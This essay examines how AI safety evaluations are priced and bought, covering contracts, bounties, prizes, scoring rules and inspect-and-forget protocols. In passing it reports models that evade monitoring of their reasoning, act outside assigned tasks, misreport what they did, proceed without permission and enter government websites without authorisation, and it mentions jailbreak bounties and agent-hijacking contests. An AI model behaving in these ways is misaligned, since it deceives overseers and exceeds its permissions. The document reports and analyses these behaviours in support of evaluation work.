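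In September 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers and planned to open the rest of the model to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI went ahead although its tests indicated that the model could evade monitoring of its written reasoning when told to try. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* adds that the British institute had seen the model take actions outside its assigned task in a minority of cases, even when the limits were explicit. OpenAI may still have considered this evidence, since its other tests suggested that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

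Releasing a model to only some users can be a better response to a dangerous capability than releasing it to everyone or withholding it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the release of an AI model as a contest between defenders and attackers, in which the developer can give defenders access first. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 95% of 150 simulated cases of the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released on a restricted basis. In such a contest, a capability result can be valuable even if it never stops a launch, because it can show how long the defenders' head start should be.

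Later in September 2026, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results, shortly before its planned October launch. This is the clearest case of a result stopping a release. In the tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue a task without asking permission. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

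The timing probably mattered as well. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Another incident would have been unusually damaging to OpenAI that month, and the same test scores might not have stopped a release at a quieter time.

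There is good evidence that results can change decisions, but outside results have more visibly led to repairs than to cancellations. The cases are also a poor sample, because the public hears mostly about models that developers announce. A test can have been worth buying even if the decision stayed the same. In the worked example, the test is worth $15 million even though 83% of tests end in a pass and the developer releases the model as it would have without a test.

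### Putting probabilities on rare catastrophes

Howard's method takes the initial probabilities as given. A company may have records for estimating the chance of a fault that appears in one product in ten, but nobody has such records for a catastrophe that has never happened. That probability has to be guessed, and the value of a test can depend heavily on the guess. Suppose a flaw would cost the world $1 trillion, while the release still earns $100 million, and no one can tell from experience whether the chance of the flaw is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 10,000, the same imperfect test is worth about $70 million to society. At 1 in 100,000, it is worth nothing, because release has a positive expected payoff even after a flag.

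The test's accuracy is just as uncertain. An evaluator can't measure how many catastrophic flaws the test catches without examples of such flaws, and a model that recognises a test might hide the flaw the evaluator is looking for.

A partial answer is to find the probabilities at which the decision would change. In the original example, a $500,000 test is worth buying for the developer if the chance of a flaw is between about 4.2% and 60%. Two managers who put that chance at 5% and 30% can agree to buy the test without settling their disagreement. This works less well for the trillion-dollar flaw, because the test starts to have value at about 1 in 80,000 and reasonable guesses could fall on either side of that figure.

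When no estimate is available, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers choose evaluations by early signs of risk, such as a model's training data or its likely number of users, and update the choice as evidence comes in. It also favours testing in tiers, so that a developer can start with cheap tests and save the burdensome ones for models that raise concern. These methods help developers decide what to test but not how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the lack of consistent criteria for this across developers as an unsolved problem.

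Adding up everyone's gains and losses also faces a moral objection, and Howard himself held a version of it. In *On Making Life and Death Decisions*, a paper in the same collection, he argued that no one may impose a large risk on other people without their consent, even if the benefits are greater. He proposed letting courts forbid any risk of death above a set limit unless whoever imposes it can show insurance that would cover the damages. A developer could hardly insure against a $1 trillion loss, so a court following Howard's rule could stop a release that put the risk to life above the limit, even if the expected payoff was positive.

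## Ways of setting the price

Suppose the imperfect test in the worked example, which is worth $15 million to the developer, costs the evaluator $2 million to run. The price could be anything from $2 million to $15 million, and an even split of the $13 million gain would make it $8.5 million. The method of setting the price affects where it falls in this range, who pays if the work overruns, and what the evaluator gains by doing the work badly.

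### Prices agreed before the result

Under a cost-plus contract, the developer pays whatever the work costs plus an agreed margin. With a 10% margin, the test costs the developer $2.2 million if all goes to plan and $4.4 million if the work takes twice as much effort. The developer bears the risk of an overrun, so the evaluator can follow up a strange finding without losing money. This suits incident investigations, where nobody can predict how much work is needed. But the evaluator also earns more by taking longer. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the same problem in AI services that charge by the token, since the provider has a reason to make its model wordy. The developer can check what the evaluator spent by asking for timesheets and computing records, but these don't show whether the spending was necessary.

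A fixed fee puts the risk of an overrun on the evaluator, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to do less work. With a fee of $3 million, the evaluator makes $1 million on a careful test and $2 million if it halves the work. If the result is then no better than that of the rushed test described earlier, it is worth only the $3 million the developer paid, and the developer may never find out. A contract can guard against this by specifying the number of runs, the token allowance and the staff, but the more it specifies, the less room the evaluator has to pursue something unexpected.

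In a competitive tender, several evaluators bid for a job that the buyer has specified. If the cheapest bidder can do the work for $2 million and the next cheapest for $2.6 million, the price will probably settle just under $2.6 million, however much the result is worth. Tenders need several capable bidders and a job whose cost they can estimate. The winner is often whoever most underestimated the cost, and must then take a loss or do less thorough work. If the buyer is also the company being evaluated, Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk that auditing turns into "rubber stamping".

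The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, buys evaluations but sells no models, so it has no commercial reason to prefer a lenient bidder. It put €9.08 million of technical assistance out to tender in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, or about €1.5 million a lot on average. Five of the lots each cover one group of risks, such as cyber offence, harmful manipulation or loss of control. A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It must supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

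A retainer is a regular fee that keeps an evaluator available. It helps a developer that needs results quickly and can't spend weeks negotiating a contract before each launch. Suppose the developer pays $6 million a year for up to three tests. Each test costs $2 million if it orders all three, but $6 million if it orders only one. Once the developer has paid, another test within the limit is free, so the developer may order tests that are worth less than they cost to run. The evaluator earns the same whether or not it does the work well. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen make a similar criticism of AI subscriptions, which let a provider save money by lowering quality. Retainers probably fit best where the work is continuous anyway, as in the two highest levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe.

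Most commissions probably involve some negotiation. An even split gives a price of $8.5 million only if both sides get nothing when talks fail, and usually at least one has an alternative. If the developer could run an equally good test itself for $4 million, it would pay no more than that, and an even split of the remaining gain would give a price of $3 million. If only one evaluator had the necessary skill, and other clients were waiting, the price could approach $15 million.

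Developers have an advantage in price negotiations because they control access to the model. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn that uncertainty about future liability could push evaluators into "exploitative contracts". For example, a 1% chance of owing $100 million adds $1 million to the expected cost of a $2 million test, so an evaluator that overlooks it and charges $2.5 million would lose $500,000 on average. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could take on this liability for a time, and could also negotiate access for evaluators to make them less dependent on contracts from developers.

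Negotiation also rewards a developer for hiding its doubts. In the earlier example, the confident developer put the chance of a flaw at 2% and would pay nothing for this test. A developer that privately puts the chance at 10% can therefore get a lower price by sounding just as confident.

### Selling to buyers with private beliefs

*The Design and Price of Information* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2018) works out how a sole seller should design and price tests when it can't observe the buyer's beliefs. The seller publishes a menu of tests with a price for each. The buyer chooses a test, pays, sees the result and acts. The model assumes the seller can make a test as accurate as it likes at no cost, and that the price cannot depend on the result, the buyer's action or the truth.

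Suppose two kinds of developer are equally common and both have the payoffs from the worked example. An unsure developer thinks there is a 10% chance of a flaw and values a perfect test at $30 million. A confident developer thinks the chance is 2% and values the same test at $6 million. The test costs $2 million to run.

If the seller charges $6 million, both kinds of developer buy and it makes $4 million on each. If it charges $30 million, only the unsure developer buys, but the seller makes $28 million on that sale, an average of $14 million per developer. The seller therefore charges $30 million, and the confident developer goes without the test, even though the test is worth $4 million more to that developer than it costs to run. Society loses more than that $4 million, because by the confident developer's own estimate, an untested release exposes other people to an expected loss of $40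 million.

The lower price is more profitable only if more than six in seven developers are confident. If testing were free, as Bergemann and colleagues assume, the threshold would be four in five.

The seller might try to serve the confident developer with a cheaper, less accurate test. Suppose this test catches half of all flaws and never raises a false alarm. It is worth $3 million to the confident developer and $15 million to the unsure one. If the seller offers it at $3 million, the unsure developer would gain $12 million by buying it, so the seller can no longer charge more than $18 million for the perfect test. The seller's average profit falls from $14 million to $8.5 million. Bergemann and colleagues show that whenever buyers choose between two actions and would all make the same choice without a test, the seller does best to offer only the perfect test, at a single price.

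A menu can pay when buyers would act differently. Replace the confident developer with a pessimist that puts the chance of a flaw at 80% and would hold its model back. It values a perfect test at $20 million, for the 20% chance of learning that it can safely earn $100 million. The seller can now offer two products:

- a perfect test for $30 million, which the unsure developer buys;
- a test for about $17 million that clears six out of seven sound models and never clears a flawed one, which the pessimist buys.

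The cheaper test suits the pessimistic developer because a clearance would change its decision about whether to release. The unsure developer already intended to release, so a clearance gains it nothing, and false alarms would stop it from releasing some sound models. The cheaper test is worth no more to this developer than the test's price, so it has no reason to switch. The seller takes in an average of about $23.6 million per developer, compared with $20 million if it sold the perfect test to both at one price.

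Bergemann and colleagues prove that when there are two possible states and two actions, the best menu never needs more than two tests. One is perfect, and the other, if the seller offers it, makes only one kind of error. Adding random noise to a result is never the best way to make a cheaper version. A later paper, *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?* (2022), notes that in this setting it is often best to sell only complete information, at the monopoly price.

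Unlike this seller, real evaluators have costs and cannot offer a perfect test. When they charge less for a narrower evaluation, it is probably because the evaluation takes less work. Few have a monopoly, though one with rare expertise or exclusive access may come close. The theory still shows which buyers drop out when a seller has market power. In one of its examples, buyers' beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and both kinds of mistake cost the same. At the price that earns the seller the most, only buyers with beliefs between 25% and 75% buy, so the most certain half of the market buys nothing.

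### Paying for a verdict or for a flaw

A contract could also tie payment to what the evaluator finds. The crudest version is a success fee, say $3 million for a pass and $1 million for a flag. In the worked example, 83% of honest tests end in a pass, so the average fee would be $2.66 million, enough to cover the cost. But an evaluator that has just found a flaw can earn another $2 million by changing its verdict. If it always does so, the test can't change any decision and has no value except as marketing. A fee for each flag would instead let the evaluator profit from false alarms.

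Bounties avoid some of this trouble because the searcher has to demonstrate a flaw to be paid. The searcher bears the risk of finding nothing, so someone with a 5% chance of success who could earn $2,000 elsewhere in the same time needs a reward of at least $40,000. The developer pays nothing for failed searches but also learns little from them, since it may not know how many people tried or how hard.

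Developers' largest bounties for safety flaws are for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI (2026) later raised the top reward to $50,000 and turned the scheme into a permanent private programme. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the dangerous answers are.

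Anthropic raised its maximum bug bounty from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Models became much harder to jailbreak over the same period, so the increase may reflect the cost of finding a jailbreak as much as the harm that finding one prevents.

Other safety bounties are smaller or narrower. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public scheme for abuse and safety risks in its products, with rewards of up to $7,500, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Some months later, the forum essay counted six rewards and a recent average of $250, the minimum. OpenAI requires a flaw to be reproducible at least half the time, although a terrorist group would need only one successful attempt, according to the essay. The essay's most likely explanation for the low count is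 that the products are robust, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI doesn't publish what it rejects. Google pays at most $20,000 and excludes jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), which compares seven developers, found no such scheme at DeepSeek and only privacy and security bounties at Meta.

OpenAI pays more for ordinary security flaws. In November 2026 it set base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical vulnerabilities and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The $172,000 includes bonuses for clear reports and for loyal researchers. These maximums are a poor guide to typical earnings. Earlier in the year, DIGIT put the security scheme's average payout over three months at $590.95.

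The difference between security and safety rewards is roughly what we would expect if the rewards reflected each finding's value to OpenAI. A security flaw exposes the company's own systems and customers, while much of the harm from a biological jailbreak would fall on strangers. The difference may also arise because security bounties are an older and more competitive market, and a skilled hacker can sell a software vulnerability elsewhere.

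A finder has little bargaining power after submitting a report. Anthropic judges jailbreaks by its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI has the same discretion over partial successes. Participants in both jailbreak schemes sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from revealing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed the problem. The finder has to trust the developer to pay fairly, and the developer's main reason to do so is to get more reports.

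Bounties also attract worthless reports. In July 2026 the software platform GitHub split its bounty scheme into a public and a private one after a flood of AI-generated submissions (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). If one report in 50 is valid and each takes two hours to check at $150 an hour, the developer spends $15,000 on checking to find each valid one, far more than the typical reward. The think tank Rethink Priorities estimates that a trial of a new AI safety bounty programme could cost $50,000 to $500,000.

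### Prizes

A prize is easier to budget for than a bounty because the sponsor fixes the total in advance. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan opened a $300,000 contest to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material they read, such as web pages. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). An equal split would cost each sponsor $75,000, less than Brundage and colleagues estimate for even a limited audit. Contestants can all attack the same models under the same rules, so the sponsors can also compare the results.

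The contestants bear nearly all the risk. Gray Swan's online community has about 15,000 members, and if every one of them entered, the average winnings would be $20. People also compete for practice, reputation or fun, so a prize can attract more work than it pays for. That surplus may not last. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than attacking the older chatbots, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The company also runs private contests for developers, with vetted participants and sometimes with models that have no safeguards.

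Public bodies have also used rewards to obtain new tests. In late 2024 the British AI Security Institute (AISI) offered to pay outsiders who built evaluations for risks from autonomous systems. It also wanted to license software that helps models perform better on such evaluations. Rewards suit test-building because the sponsor can try a finished test on models it already understands before paying.

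### Paying for accurate probabilities

An evaluator's report can include a probability, such as a 47% chance that the model has a serious flaw. A proper scoring rule sets the payment so that the evaluator expects to earn most by stating the probability it really believes. The simplest is the quadratic rule:

payment = *A* − *B*(*x* − *r*)²

Here *r* is the reported probability of a flaw, and *x* is 1 if the model turns out to have the flaw and 0 if it doesn't. *A* is the maximum payment and *B* is the stake, the most the evaluator can lose. If the evaluator really believes the probability is *p*, it expects to receive

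*A* − *B*[*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²] = *A* − *Bp*(1 − *p*) − *B*(*r* − *p*)²

The report *r* appears only in the last term, which reduces the expected payment unless *r* equals *p*, so an evaluator maximises its expected pay by reporting honestly. With a maximum of $3 million and a stake of $2 million, an evaluator that believes the probability is 47% expects about $2.5 million from an honest report. If it reports 10% to please the developer, its expected pay falls by about $275,000.

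The rule is much weaker at rewarding effort. An evaluator could skip the test and report 10%, the estimate everyone started with. Doing the test properly would raise its expected score by only $56,000 but would cost $2 million. The stake would have to be about $71 million for the score alone to make the work worthwhile. An evaluator that passed a flawed model would then lose about $68 million, which no small non-profit could pay. A scoring rule therefore works better as a bonus on top of a fee that covers the cost.

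It is also nearly useless for very rare events. An evaluator that believes the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 but reports 1 in 100,000 loses less than two cents in expected pay, even with a $2 million stake. In the earlier trillion-dollar example, the difference between those two probabilities determined whether the test had any value to society.

The biggest difficulty is that the rule works only if someone finds out whether the model was flawed. If the developer holds a flagged model back, nobody may ever find out, in which case *x* has no value and the formula can't set a payment. Suppose the contract pays a flat $2.9 million in such cases. An evaluator that believes there is a 10% chance of a flaw expects $2.82 million from an honest report, so it earns more by raising a false alarm. If the flat payment is $2 million instead, an evaluator that believes the chance is 47% does better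 to report 24%, just under the developer's break-even point of 25%, because the developer then releases the model and the evaluator expects about $2.4 million.

A flat payment of $2.625 million removes both temptations, because an evaluator that puts the risk at exactly 25% would expect the same amount from an honest report on a released model. But the evaluator has no financial reason to distinguish a 30% risk from a 90% risk, since it earns the same for both. To set the payment, the developer also has to reveal its break-even point, which it may not want to do.

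The developer can plant known flaws in some copies of a model, mix in copies without them, and score the evaluator on whether it can tell which are which. Because the developer already knows the right answers, this is safer than releasing a few flagged models at random to see whether they are really flawed, which would be reckless if a flaw is serious. The method assumes that an evaluator that finds planted flaws is also good at finding real ones, which may not be true for a kind of flaw nobody has thought of.

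Checking an evaluator in this way costs money, so the developer may want to do it selectively. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment in which a customer wanted an AI service to use its best language model but couldn't see which of three models had answered. Under the best contract, the customer checked the length of each answer, which was free, and paid for a closer quality check only when the answer was short. This left the customer 14% better off than the best simpler contract. A developer could likewise read an evaluator's records first and use planted flaws where the work looks cursory.

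### Which prices follow value

One way to compare these methods is to vary the test's value and see whether the price changes. If the developer's estimate of the probability of a flaw rises from 10% to 25%, the test's value to the developer rises from $15 million to $52.5 million, while the work still costs $2 million.

| Method | Price when the test is worth $15 million | Price when it is worth $52.5 million |
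|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus, 10% margin | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Tender, next bidder's cost $2.6 million | About $2.6 million | About $2.6 million |
| Even split of the gain | $8.5 million | $27.25 million |
| 20% of the improvement in the developer's payoff | $3 million on average | $10.5 million on average |

Under cost-plus contracts and tenders, the price tracks the evaluator's costs. Fixed fees and retainers also track costs when competition is strong, but otherwise they depend on bargaining power. The sponsor fixes the amount of a bounty or prize. Under an even split, the price tracks the evaluation's value to the developer, but only if the evaluator knows that value, which the developer has an incentive to understate.

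The method in the last row is the only one here that ties the price to the evaluation's value without asking the developer to state that value each time. The evaluator receives 20% of whatever the developer makes or loses on the model, minus 20% of what the developer would have expected to make without a test. Honest advice gives the evaluator the highest expected pay because it leads to the best decision for the developer. An unreleased model earns nothing whether or not it is flawed, so the payment can be calculated without finding out.

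Few evaluators could sign such a contract. In the $15 million case, the evaluator would earn $8 million on a sound release but would owe $12 million each time the developer held a model back and $72 million after missing a flaw. If the contract excluded these losses, the evaluator would earn money only from releases, much as it would with a success fee for a pass. It would also have a direct financial interest in the developer's profits, which rules against evaluators owning shares are meant to prevent.

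None of these prices reflects the losses of people outside the contract unless someone pays on their behalf. Even a price set as an exact share of the developer's gain would be based on $15 million, while the test can be worth $175 million to society.

Pricing by value isn't always desirable, either. In the two-developer example, the seller's value-based price leaves one developer untested, while a price near the $2 million cost would get both tested. The best reason to pay more than cost is to get a better test. Catching 90% of flaws instead of 80% is worth another $3 million to the developer in the worked example, but a cost-plus evaluator earns only its margin on the extra work.

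A workable contract might therefore pay the cost of the agreed work plus a bonus for accuracy on planted flaws. The bonus could be $1 million for each additional ten percentage points of flaws caught, which is a third of what the improvement is worth to the developer. Ten more percentage points of false alarms would cost the developer $9 million by holding back sound models, so the contract should deduct the same share, $3 million. The evaluator would then earn more for a more useful test, and the same amount whether the real model passed or failed.

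## Inspecting a result before paying for it

The contracts described so far set a price, or a rule for setting one, before the evaluator runs the test. But sometimes the result already exists. An outside researcher may have found a way around a public model's safeguards, or an evaluator may have tested the model for an insurer and now want to sell the same report to the developer.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information. Buyers don't know what information is worth to them until they have it, and by then they have "in effect acquired it without cost".

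Evaluations are especially exposed to this because a single sentence from a hundred-page report, describing which safeguard fails and on what kind of request, may let the developer's engineers reproduce the flaw in an afternoon. In the worked example, a developer that can repair any flaw for $50 million would pay at most $23.5 million to commission the imperfect test. If an evaluator has already confirmed a flaw, the finding is worth up to $350 million to the same developer, which would otherwise lose $300 million by releasing the model and can now earn $50 million by repairing it first.

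A commissioned test avoids the paradox because the two sides sign a contract before there is a result to inspect. The developer still can't judge the quality of the work in advance, but that is a separate problem. Bounties are fully exposed to the paradox because the finder has to submit a jailbreak before the developer decides what to pay for it. An evaluator that knows of a dangerous flaw in a released model also has a moral reason to report it without waiting for payment, which further weakens its bargaining position.

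Arrow expected buyers who can't inspect information to judge it by the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose half of reports are worth $1 million to a developer and half are worth nothing. A developer that can't tell them apart will pay at most $500,000. If a good report costs $700,000 to produce, evaluators will stop producing good ones for sale, and developers will then stop buying.

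Arrow also pointed out that once information exists, society does best if everyone can have it for the cost of passing it on. A developer that reads about a flaw and repairs it without paying benefits the public, but the harm comes later, when nobody wants to pay for a search for the next flaw.

### Reputation, samples, confidentiality and escrow

An evaluator with a good record can sell a report unseen, because the buyer expects it to be as good as the earlier ones. Relying on reputation helps established organisations more than newcomers. It also works poorly when findings vary widely in value, since even an excellent evaluator will find nothing serious in most models.

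A seller can also show a sample, such as the name of the affected model, the type of risk and a severity score. A sample that helps the buyer judge the report better also gives away more of its content. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which could have helped rival programmes merely by revealing that it had achieved a controlled chain reaction. A developer that hears of a serious flaw in how its model handles biology questions likewise knows where to look for the flaw.

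Cryptography offers a more precise kind of sample, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a seller prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But the buyer has to know which statements to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds using very little petrol, expects a forklift, and receives an elephant. Similarly, a developer could verify that a prompt defeats its safeguards and learn only after paying that the prompt works on a version the developer retired months ago.

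Under a confidentiality agreement, the buyer can read everything but promises not to use it without paying. To enforce this promise, the seller has to detect a breach, gather evidence and prove harm, which Stephenson and colleagues consider costly and uncertain. A developer accused of using a finding could say its own staff had already discovered the flaw, and an outsider would struggle to disprove this. The promise would also, perversely, forbid a developer that declined to pay from repairing a dangerous flaw it had read about.

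In escrow, a third party holds the money and the report until both sides have met their obligations, so neither side can keep both. The developer still doesn't learn what the report is worth unless the third party is an expert who can read it and advise them. Both sides have to accept that expert, who will still know the finding if the sale falls through.

### A buyer's agent that forgets

A software agent can forget, at least in principle. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated marketplace, the Information Bazaar, in which language models buy and sell text for the people they represent. A purchase goes as follows:

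1. The buyer's agent posts a question and the most it may spend.
2. Sellers' agents search their own documents and reply with quotes. Each quote contains the full text of a passage, its price and a relevance score.
3. The buyer's agent removes duplicates, keeps up to 50 of the most relevant quotes, and uses a second model to narrow these down to three.
4. A language model reads the three passages and their prices, and decides which to buy.
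5. The marketplace pays the sellers of the chosen passages and erases the rest from the agent's memory.
6. The agent may ask follow-up questions and buy more. It then writes an answer using only what it has bought.

Rahaman and colleagues stocked the market with 725 research papers on language models and tested it with 110 questions. They generated each question from one passage, the "gold passage", so they knew where a good answer was. In one experiment, they compared agents that could read the passages with agents that saw only the titles of papers and sections. The table shows how reading changed the agents' choices, in percentage points.

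| Model | Bought only the gold passage | Bought it along with others | Bought only other passages | Bought nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | +18.3 | −13.1 | −6.7 | +3.6 |
| GPT-4 | +17.2 | +1.4 | −14.8 | −6.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | +4.8 | +3.8 | −3.5 | −6.7 |

Inspection made GPT-4 about 19 percentage points more likely to buy the gold passage. It made Llama 2 only about 5 points more likely to do so, and most of Llama 2's improvement came from no longer buying other passages along with the gold one.

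To test how the agents responded to price, the researchers offered two other passages at $10 each and varied the price of the gold passage from $0 to $80 over 30 questions. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the alternatives as the gold passage's price rose. Llama 2 avoided the gold passage when it was very cheap, perhaps because the model treated a low price as a sign of low quality.

The researchers also gave Llama 2 agents budgets of $10 to $200 in a market where an average passage cost about $10. Answers improved as the budget grew. For the same amount spent, agents that could inspect passages before buying tended to give better answers, especially at higher spending. When agents chose passages by title alone, their answers stopped improving after about $50. GPT-4 judged the answers, and in a sample of 50 it agreed with two human judges about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

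The agents also made mistakes unrelated to content. All three models' choices depended on the order of the passages. When offered two rewordings of the same passage at the same price, GPT-3.5 often failed to choose sensibly unless it first simulated a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money.

The models tested are now several generations old, and current ones would probably judge the passages much better. The set-up also limits the results, because the sellers didn't try to deceive anyone and the text was already written. Recognising a passage that answers a question is also much easier for a language model than judging whether an evaluator's measurements are sound.

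### Why forgetting makes a sale possible

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) analyses forgetting with game theory. Game theorists describe what a player knows by grouping the situations the player can't tell apart. Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill that merges some of these groups, so that a player who could distinguish two situations no longer can. The player remembers taking the pill, and the other players can see that the player has taken it.

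If this solution to Arrow's paradox were applied to an evaluation, the developer would first pay the price into escrow, and its agent would then read the report. If the agent accepts, the evaluator gets the money and the developer gets the report. If the agent declines, it must forget the report before the developer gets its money back, because a developer that had already been refunded would have no reason to make its agent forget.

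A developer that remembers a finding after inspecting it can use it without paying. The pill makes the developer forget the finding unless it pays, so the developer buys whenever the finding is worth more to it than the price. The evaluator can therefore safely show everything before the sale.

Schlegel and Sun add that a buyer could require the seller to forget as well, to keep the information exclusive. That might be reasonable for a trade secret, but it would let a developer buy an adverse report and eliminate the only other copy. A milder version of this problem arises when only the buyer's agent forgets. Suppose a flaw would cost the developer $1 million and other people $2 billion, and the evaluator asks $2 million for the finding. An agent that considers only the developer's interests will decline and forget, and the developer will release the model without knowing about the flaw.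 The evaluator can still warn a regulator or the public if its contract allows this. Legal duties to keep records may also forbid the deletion, as discussed later.

The same device can limit information to a single use. A developer might let an evaluator's agent read internal incident records for one assessment, knowing that the agent will keep only its conclusions. This could make developers more willing to share their records, but it would also make the conclusions harder for others to check.

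### Secure hardware

Forgetting works only if the seller believes the agent will forget the report, and a developer that runs the agent on its own computers could easily keep a copy. Stephenson and colleagues propose running the agent in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed proof of which program is running, so both sides can check that the program will delete the report.

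In this protocol, the seller's agent and the buyer's agent run inside the enclave. The seller's agent reveals the information, and the two bargain over a price up to a limit the buyer has set. If both accept, the enclave releases the information to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either refuses, or time runs out, the enclave deletes the whole session.

Enclaves are not perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, *k* of which would have to collude to steal it. If each colluder has a chance *p* of getting caught and would then pay a penalty *C*, the secret is safe as long as its value is at most

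*kC* · [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ] / (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The fraction is the chance that at least one colluder gets caught, divided by the chance that they all escape. With a 30% chance of detection and a $10 million penalty, one provider can protect a secret worth up to about $4 million, and three can protect a secret worth up to about $57 million. The $350 million finding from the worked example would need six providers. If a seller's information is worth more than the limit, the seller can reveal part of it. Stephenson and colleagues show that this is still better for both sides than revealing nothing.

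The limit depends heavily on the chance of detection, *p*, which is hard to know. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that infer an enclave's secrets from the timing of its operations or its pattern of memory access. If such an attack leaves no trace, *p* is close to zero and the hardware can protect almost no value.

Stephenson and colleagues also consider agents that make random mistakes about the price. They measure values on a scale from 0 to 1 and give the seller 60% of the value. On average, the buyer gains until errors reach 0.4 without a spending limit, or 0.6 with one. They assume that errors are unrelated to the information's complexity, which is doubtful for evaluations because a subtle finding is harder to price and more likely to matter.

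### What the decision to buy reveals

Even a perfectly forgetful agent reveals something about the result, because it has to tell the developer whether it bought the report. Suppose that, in the worked example without the option of repair, an evaluator offers a finished but sealed report for $8.5 million, the price from an even split. Only a flag would change the developer's decision, so a sensible agent buys only if the report flags the model. If the agent declines, the developer can infer that the model passed.

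The developer therefore learns the verdict every time but pays only for flags, which occur in 17% of tests. The evaluator collects an average of about $1.4 million per test, less than the $2 million the test cost. To average $8.5 million, it would have to charge $50 million for each report the agent buys. It would then earn money only when it raised a flag, so it would have the same temptation to raise false alarms as under a fee for each flag.

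Inspect-and-forget protocols protect the details of a finding much better than the verdict, because a yes or no can reveal that a flaw exists but not how to reproduce it. A developer could learn more by sending its agent back repeatedly with different instructions, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities. The evaluator should therefore limit the number of inspections and approve the agent's instructions in advance.

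An offer to sell a report may reveal information before the developer inspects anything. An evaluator that asks $50 million for a report has probably found a flaw, and the developer may then look for it on its own instead of paying. The evaluator could avoid revealing this by offering a sealed report on every model it tests, at a price posted before testing, but the sale would then be much like an ordinary commission.

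Information can also leak from the buyer. Schlegel and Sun note that news of a large company's interest in acquiring a smaller one can push up the smaller company's share price. A developer that buys a report shows the evaluator that it probably didn't know about the flaw and takes it seriously. If the purchase becomes public, customers and attackers learn this too.

### Omissions, mistakes and manipulation

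An agent can read an entire report and still miss something the seller left out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example that fits the developer's decision well. The buyer initially gives an event a 10% chance. The seller knows one fact that would raise the estimate to 40%, and a second that would then lower it to 20%.

Suppose the event is a serious flaw in the model. The developer in the worked example breaks even on release when the probability of a flaw is 25%. If the seller reveals only the first fact, the developer expects to lose $60 million by releasing the model, so the fact seems worth $60 million. If the seller reveals both, the developer releases the model as it would have anyway, so the two facts together are worth nothing to it. The seller therefore earns more, without lying, by withholding the second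 fact.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's remedy is to let the buyer's agent ask the market whether the first report is worth buying before it decides. Other sellers then offer context or corrections. A second agent inspects those offers and can ask the market about them in the same way, and the process can repeat up to a fixed depth. The agents can use whatever they buy at deeper levels in all the decisions above.

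That last rule matters because a correction may affect the original choice as well as the decision about what to buy. In their example, a diner choosing a meal learns that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and then that boiling removes the toxins. A diner who uses the fact about boiling only to decide which warnings to buy, and then forgets it, will choose rice even though boiled legumes would be better.

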